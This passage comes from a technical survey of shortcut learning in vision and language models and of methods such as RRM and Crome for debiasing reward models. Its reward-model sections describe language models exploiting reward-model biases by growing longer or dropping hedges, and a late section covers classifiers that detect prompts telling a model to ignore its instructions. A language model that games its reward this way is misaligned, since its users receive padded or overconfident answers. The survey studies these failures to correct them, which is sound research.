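Three versions of CLIP, none trained on ImageNet, were less affected but still lost 3.6 to 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Many carton photographs in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some of these versions, have the same kind of watermark. A larger dataset can therefore contain the same artefact as a smaller one if both come from the web.

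The next table shows how targeted augmentation affected three ImageNet shortcuts in a ResNet-50 with only its final layer retrained. Each figure is the change in accuracy when the shortcut becomes unhelpful.

| Training | Watermark added | Texture replaced | Background from another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −25.4 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | −5.8 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Style transfer | −25.9 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
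| Background augmentation | −25.0 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Each augmentation helped mainly with its own shortcut. Li and colleagues also report that style transfer and background augmentation made the watermark shortcut stronger, citing a rise in the accuracy gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence than ImageNet that fixing one shortcut worsens another.

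### Shortcuts that weaken together

Correcting for one shortcut can also reduce reliance on others. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. These traces can predict what a photograph shows because people photograph different subjects in different ways. For example, LAION images with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

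To test whether correlations between a photograph's subject and its camera settings matter, researchers trained networks with CLIP's method on three LAION subsets of 6.4 million images each. The correlation was strong in one subset, weak in another and left unaltered in the third. Differences between cameras interfered most with recognising a photograph's subject in the network trained on the strongly correlated subset.

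Reducing sensitivity to JPEG compression also made networks less sensitive to other traces, including those left by the camera. Stojnić and colleagues note that this contradicts the UrbanCars results. The results likely differ because these traces all affect fine pixel patterns, so a network may detect them with some of the same features. A cow and a forest road have little in common visually, and training a network to ignore one does not make it ignore the other.

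### Zero-shot classification and CLIP's training data

CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To classify a new image $x$, a developer writes a prompt $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a truck", and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image:

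$$f(x) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text networks. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the task. A zero-shot model does not use the UrbanCars training set, so any tendency to associate trucks with fields must come from the web data it was trained on.

CLIP does far better than ImageNet classifiers on some natural shifts. In Li and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet-trained vision transformer lost 53.2 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R, while a zero-shot CLIP model of similar size lost 6.3. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training data and found that learning from captions contributed little by itself.

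But web data have their own spurious correlations. In 2024, Wang and colleagues collected photographs of animals on unusual backgrounds chosen to be difficult for CLIP models. These backgrounds lowered accuracy for many CLIP models but had little effect on ImageNet classifiers. Test sets designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers can therefore make CLIP look more robust than it is.

### Model size and training data in 194 models

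*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models in zero-shot classification. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets contained 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

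| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, but model size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. One model with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%, while another with 83.0% had a worst-group accuracy of 31.2%.

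The correlation between model size and accuracy also fell as more cues conflicted with the car, from 0.52 when the background and object both matched to 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between dataset size and accuracy was above 0.5 in both cases. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 sets of such models, which gave 26 pairs:

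| Effect of a larger model | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Pairs that improved | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Pairs that got worse | 1 | 16 | 13 |

The safest conclusion from the UrbanCars results is that model size has no consistent effect. The average drop for larger models comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine pairs lost 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 gained 1.5. The pairs also overlap, because a set with four sizes contributes six of them. Results varied greatly within families too. In one SigLIP2 set, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for the smallest model, 34.4% for the middle one and 50.4% for the largest.

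### How much curation explains

Sarridis and colleagues also emphasise the quality of the training data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset of about two billion examples, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars. Models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the whole gap to curation, but other comparisons from the same study are less favourable:

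| Curated dataset | UrbanCars, worst group (%) | Less curated dataset of similar size | UrbanCars, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.7 | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 54.1 |
| DFN-2B | 62.8 | LAION-2B | 62.2 |
| DataComp-1B | 62.0 | CommonPool-1B | 62.0 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 49.7 | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 54.1 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 47.5 | LAION-400M | 60.3 |

Curated data had a clear advantage in only one of these five comparisons. The averages also mix different architectures, and DFNDR-2B was developed alongside MobileCLIP2, the model family with the highest average on UrbanCars. Either the data or the models' design could explain the good results. Curation may still matter, but its benefit seems to depend on how developers filter the data.

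A correlation across public models cannot show what would happen if a developer changed one thing. Developers with more data may also use better training methods, and models from the same family are not independent evidence. A causal test would require training the same architecture on datasets that differ only in size or filtering.

Results also depend on the prompts. With a different set of 80 templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak. A model can also have a low worst-group score without using a shortcut. If the prompts make "country" the more likely answer for every image, accuracy will be low on urban cars whatever the background.

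### SpuriVerse: 124 shortcuts in image questions

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so their shortcuts can involve almost any subject. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for these shortcuts in the models' errors instead of choosing them in advance:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors.
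2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, an image generator made ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the images with the feature.

This left 124 shortcuts. For example, an umbrella could lead a model to say that a sunny scene was rainy, and ski poles could lead it to say that a walking person was skiing.

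Fifteen models scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the 124 original questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, compared with 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same tests. GPT-4o had already answered the original questions incorrectly, so its low score is a result of the selection, and other models with similar weaknesses would also score poorly. The generated images with the spurious feature are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 51.5% on them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to models from late 2026.

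Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on two smaller models. Yang and colleagues trained them on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen shortcuts (%) | Llama, ordinary questions (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen shortcuts (%) | Qwen, ordinary questions (%) |
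|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original questions with shortcuts | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen shortcuts, but ordinary accuracy fell by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the drop.

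Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of paying attention to the whole scene. But the models may also have learned a new shortcut of rejecting the most obvious answer. This would work on the generated training images because the misleading feature always suggests a wrong answer. It would also work on unseen shortcuts, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Training on images where the same feature is sometimes misleading and sometimes helpful would better test whether the models had learned to look at the whole scene.

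Fine-tuning on the generated images improves average accuracy only if misleading questions are common. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 43.2 points on these questions and lowered it by 14.0 points on ordinary ones, so misleading questions would have to make up about a quarter of the total to break even. Reviewers confirmed only 194 cases among 55,911 questions in the source tests, although this count excludes shortcuts that did not cause GPT-4o to make a mistake.

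### How fine-tuning can erode robustness

Fine-tuning can make a model less robust even when the new data contain no shortcut. Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that fine-tuning a whole pretrained network often gave higher in-distribution accuracy than training only a new final layer, but lower accuracy under large distribution shifts. Fine-tuning changes the features for inputs like the new training data but leaves those for other inputs largely unchanged. The new final layer then fits only the changed features.

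A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a pretrained network computes one feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and that its prediction is $vh$. The correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, so $v$ should be 1. In the fine-tuning data, however, $x_2$ is always 0. If $v$ starts at 0 and training uses small gradient steps, the results are:

| What training changes | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Final prediction |
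|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $v$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | $x_1 + 0.79x_2$ |

Both models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. In the second, $v$ and $b_1$ both change to reduce the error, while $b_2$ receives no gradient because $x_2$ is always 0 in that data. The model then gives the wrong answer whenever $x_2$ is not 0, even though the pretrained feature was sufficient for the right one. Kumar and colleagues propose training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, $v$ would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so no error would remain to distort the features.

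### Limiting what adaptation can change

Several methods from 2026 restrict how far adaptation can move a model from its starting point. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, keep an ERM-trained network as it is and add a small correction to its output. They use held-out examples and give more weight to those where the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. They then find the $k$ directions in which the features of these weighted examples vary most. If $e(x)$ is the feature vector, $V_k$ contains these directions and $f(x)$ is the original output, the new output is

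$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

Training changes only the small matrix $A$, which starts at zero. The correction cannot affect predictions through any other direction in the features.

Without group labels for training or tuning, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On the two clinical datasets, it beat ERM by 0.9 points for a heart-disease registry and 6.1 for intensive-care records. The experiments used ResNet-50, BERT and small networks for tabular data, so they do not show whether the method would preserve CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

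Stojnić and colleagues tested a similar restriction on CLIP and other pretrained models. They left each model unchanged and trained one linear layer on top to hide JPEG settings, while a loss term kept the new features close to the original ones. This consistently reduced the influence of image processing and camera traces on recognition.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions. The method freezes the vision network and trains a small set of added weights and the layer that connects vision to language. One part of the loss discourages the model from reporting an object when only its usual background is visible. In one version, another part penalises changes to the model's answers on images that show the object. The method reduced false reports of absent objects on several models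 and maintained or improved overall performance in most of the settings tested. However, one version of the training data leaves out images of objects on their usual backgrounds, which the researchers kept for evaluation. A model could therefore do well on that training data by always answering that the object suggested by the background is absent.

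## Reward models and language models: length and sentence structure as shortcuts

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. People often choose the longer of two answers, so a reward model can learn length as a shortcut. A language model trained on its scores then writes longer answers, which are not necessarily better. Data augmentation has reduced the reliance on length, but recent reward models still give higher scores to confident wording, and penalising length can make a language model overconfident. Language models can also learn shortcuts, such as linking a sentence structure to a subject area.

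### How a reward model learns length

The training data for a reward model consist of prompts with two answers each and a label for the answer that people preferred. The reward model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The standard Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that the first answer wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

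Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by counting words. Suppose the model can also judge content, and the answer with better content wins 70% of the time, independently of length. The best-fitting reward then adds $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for being longer and $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ for better content, so a longer answer with worse content scores higher than a shorter answer with better content.

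Developers next train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, the best possible language model produces answers with probability

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that the starting model produces four kinds of answer equally often:

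| Answer | Reward | Share before training (%) | Share after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, weak content | 0 | 25 | 0.9 |
| Short, good content | 0.85 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Long, weak content | 1.39 | 25 | 14.6 |
| Long, good content | 2.23 | 25 | 79.5 |

Good answers become more common, but long answers increase even more, and long weak answers end up almost three times as common as short good ones. A real language model can also write answers longer than any in the preference data, for example by repeating itself. The preference data provide no evidence that this kind of length makes an answer better, but the reward model may still reward it.

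This distribution shift falls between a natural shift and an adversarial perturbation. Training selects the answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly, even though nobody is deliberately exploiting its errors. The shift can also be large, because the language model can rewrite the whole answer.

### How much of the improvement is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations with two answers written by a language model, one intended to be helpful and the other unhelpful.

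| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Accuracy of the reward model (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate against the starting model (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
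| Win rate after training on length alone (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards for answers of similar length hardly rose. The share of improvement not explained by length was larger on Stack, perhaps partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

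The language models in the last row were rewarded only for getting close to a target length, and they did about as well as those trained with a learned reward model. The judges were also language models and may favour long answers, which would not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on length gave 118 tokens and 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the language model has to add descriptive detail to make its answers longer. Length is not purely spurious, because a longer answer can contain more information.

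Human raters preferred the longer answer in only slightly more than half of the WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together throughout training. In the few pairs with a large difference, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, including many pairs where raters preferred the shorter one. The correlation seems to have arisen because the model learned the easy pairs and little else, as expected from simplicity bias.

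### Penalising length and balancing the data

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. It is simple to add, but its right size is hard to determine. In the example above, a penalty of 1.39 on long answers would exactly cancel the shortcut. With a penalty of 2.5, a short answer with weak content would score 0.27 higher than a long one with good content.

Singhal and colleagues found that a length penalty often stopped training from working at all. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from standard training.

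They also balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. The table shows how this balancing and random pairing each affected the reward model. Random pairing is a form of augmentation that adds pairs in which an answer people had rejected is labeled better than an answer to a different prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy (%), correlation with length | Stack | RLCD |
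|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5, 0.72 | 70, 0.55 | 80, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6, −0.13 | 61.9, −0.09 | 73.1, 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5, 0.35 | 72.6, 0.37 | 80, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy on all three, partly because length also helps predict the test labels. On Stack, the less accurate reward model produced a better language model, which won 57% of comparisons with standard training and wrote shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257). A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness for training.

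Random pairing preserved accuracy and roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, but reducing the correlation did not always shorten answers. On RLCD, the language model's answers grew from 94 tokens under standard training to 112 with random pairing.

### RRM: answers taken from other prompts

Liu and colleagues developed a more systematic version of random pairing. Their robust reward model (RRM) is meant to ignore any feature of an answer that is unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Developers don't have to list these features in advance.

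For each prompt, the method takes the winning and losing answers to two other prompts and adds 14 new pairs:

- Eight pairs compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to another prompt. The on-topic answer always wins, even if people had rejected it in the original comparison.
- Six pairs compare two off-topic answers, and the label is a tie.

Suppose again that the longer answer wins 80% of the original comparisons. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the on-topic answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one. Counting each tie as half a win, the longer answer now wins $(0.8 + 14 \times 0.5)/15 = 52\%$ of the time, so length barely predicts the label. The same argument applies to bold type.

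Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much. The researchers therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose 14.0 points on difficult chat questions and 5.4 points on safety, but fell 4.0 points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and code.

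They then used the reward models for best-of-64 sampling, which generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of its own answers that the reward model has ranked. The table shows win rates against GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. ODIN is an earlier method that learns separate rewards for length and quality.

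| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Ordinary win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 1,770 |

With DPO, RRM improved the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the ordinary win rate by only 2. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from answers that win about as often but are 29% shorter. RRM also beat ODIN on both win rates, although ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations (8.39 versus 8.31 out of 10).

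With the augmentation, the longer answer still wins 80% of the time in the example when both answers are on topic, so length remains a useful shortcut for those pairs. A flexible reward model could learn to check relevance first and use length only when both are on topic. The shorter answers suggest that this did not happen much, but the method does not rule it out.

### Causal rubrics

RRM teaches a reward model what to ignore, but relevance to the prompt is the only aspect of quality it adds examples of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also add examples of what makes an answer good. Their method, Crome, is a relative of the counterfactual edits that crowd workers made to film reviews, with a language model as the editor:

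1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer so that one of these qualities becomes better or worse. The better version wins the new comparison.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

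The third step deals with side effects of the second. For instance, a clearer answer may also be longer, so training on the rewritten pairs alone could strengthen the length shortcut. The third step therefore matches the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Clarity no longer matters, but the answers still differ in length, so the model learns not to reward length alone.

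If $\Delta$ is the difference between two rewards, the loss combines both kinds of pair:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a tie adds least to the loss when the two rewards are equal (0.69) and adds 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three methods on the same preference data. These are the RewardBench accuracies for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly:

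| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

RRM's gain was smaller here than in its original evaluation, and it lowered safety accuracy instead of raising it, so its effect depends on the training data. In all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two types of reward model, Crome scored 6 to 12 points higher than RRM on safety, but it scored lower on difficult chat questions in three of them.

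Part of Crome's advantage may come from the knowledge of the language model that writes the edits. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Crome's improvement in robustness over RRM is also modest. On reWordBench, which rewrites the test items without changing their meaning, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%. Crome therefore scores higher on the rewritten items mostly because it was more accurate to begin with.

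Removing ties from RRM hardly changed the results, but every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without. The difference could be because Crome's rewritten answers introduce new side effects that the ties correct.

### Biases that remain

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models and an older one. The five did not include RRM or Crome, but one led the leaderboard of RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench.

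The length test used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. Padding should not affect how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. The older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models did worse, so attempts to correct the length bias seem to have gone too far.

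All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one is less misleading. The study found that the order of answers, agreement with the user and similarity to a particular language model's style affected the scores too.

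Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. They computed the average internal features of hedged and unhedged answers, took the direction $p$ between the two averages and removed it from the features $h$ of every new answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Here $p$ is a unit vector. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench2. It did not work well for agreement with the user or for writing style, which no single direction seems to capture.

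RewardBench2 itself contains some of these shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their automatic search for surface patterns on the benchmark's six parts. They weren't looking specifically for length and formatting, but found that these helped predict the label in several parts. A good score on RewardBench2 therefore doesn't prove that a reward model ignores length.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another, as with the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty,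 confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One possible reason is that leaving out qualifications saves tokens and also earns a higher score from a reward model that favors unhedged answers.

Tests on a fixed set of answers would miss this, because the language model changes which answers it writes once the reward changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. They reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models or to select among their answers, then measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and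 correctness together.

### Sentence structure and subject area

Shortcuts can also affect how a language model interprets a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate a subject area with the sentence structures common in it. They define a structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure.

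For a controlled test, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 factual statements from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always appeared in its own sentence structure. They then tested the models on five versions of each prompt: the exact wording, one with synonyms swapped in, one with antonyms, one with random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a new structure. They also put facts into the structure of a different subject area, such as a question about a country in the structure used for genres.

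| Version of the prompt | 1B: usual structure, other area's structure | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

With the exact wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the structure came from another area, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. Substituting antonyms changed the prompt's meaning but made almost no difference to accuracy as long as the structure stayed the same. Accuracy was low with random words, however, so structure alone was not enough, despite the Paris example. The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut when the correlation is perfect, which is rare in ordinary training data.

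Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on two tasks from a public collection of instructions. On a tweet sentiment task, accuracy on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. On a natural language inference task, accuracy fell by 15, 23 and 31 points, respectively.

These drops probably overstate the effect. For existing models, the researchers did not know which structures belonged to which area, so they counted a prompt as familiar if the model answered its exact wording correctly and as unfamiliar if it did not. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the first error. The antonym and random-word prompts are more informative, because a model that relies on structure should still do well on them in familiar cases.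 On the tweets, OLMo 2 scored only 0.46 and 0.15, which is about as consistent with relying on particular words as with relying on structure.

The researchers could confirm only for OLMo 2 that the training data included these tasks, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. As a remedy, they recommend more varied sentence structures within each subject area, which would work like targeted augmentation, but they did not test this.

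### Leaving out whole datasets

Data for many language tasks come from several sources, so a random split puts every source in both the training and the test data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this affects classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and the classifiers took a language model's internal features as input. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the source was enough to label any prompt from those eleven, much as recognising the hospital helped predict pneumonia.

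Fomin compared three ways of evaluating the same kind of classifier, with features from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Evaluation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation (random splits of all the data) | 0.996 |
| Official test sets from the same sources | 0.997 |
| Each dataset left out of training in turn | 0.912 |

The official test sets did not reveal the problem either. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower when the test dataset was left out of training. Datasets with only one label do not explain the whole difference, since accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

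Some of the drop may have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack, which makes the task harder for any classifier. The AUC of 0.912 is also based on a single ranking of scores from separately trained classifiers, and differences in their scales could lower it. But a developer who expects prompts from new sources also faces kinds of attack missing from the training data, so leaving out whole datasets still gives a more realistic estimate than random splits.

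## Comparing methods across datasets

No debiasing or augmentation method is best on every dataset. Studies that test many methods in the same way find that rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer often help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but no method reliably helps when a group is missing from the training data. The ranking of methods also depends on whether the developer has group labels. Researchers have tried to predict the best method for a new dataset, with mixed results.

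### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench for *Change is Hard* to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. Six contain photographs (including Waterbirds and CelebA), two contain general text (MultiNLI and CivilComments), and four contain X-rays or clinical notes. For every method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best one, and used it to train again with three random seeds. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

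The methods include ERM, Group DRO, Just Train Twice, last-layer retraining and Mixup. Two others are LISA, which blends training examples within and across attribute values, and classifier retraining (CRT), which refits the final layer on class-balanced data. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent without group labels.

| Method | Average, 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | MultiNLI | NICO++ (objects in six contexts) |
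|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 69.1 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 35.0 |
| Mixup | 60.0 | 77.5 | 37.4 | 66.8 | 30.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 30.6 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 64.1 | 31.1 |
| CRT | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 65.4 | 33.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 66.2 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 38.0 |

Last-layer retraining had the highest average, but it beat ERM on only six of the 12 datasets and did slightly worse on the other six. Almost half of its average gain came from CheXpert, where about 90% of the images belong to one class and methods that only balance the classes gained nearly as much.

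Yang and colleagues also rebalanced the final classifier and the rest of the network separately, and averaged the results by the main type of shift in each dataset:

| Part rebalanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The comparison uses worst-group accuracy relative to ERM. Rebalancing the classifier helped with spurious correlations, which fits the earlier experiments on Waterbirds. It did not help with attributes that were only rare, where better features helped a little. When an attribute was missing from training, neither rebalancing nor better features helped, because there were no examples to give more weight.

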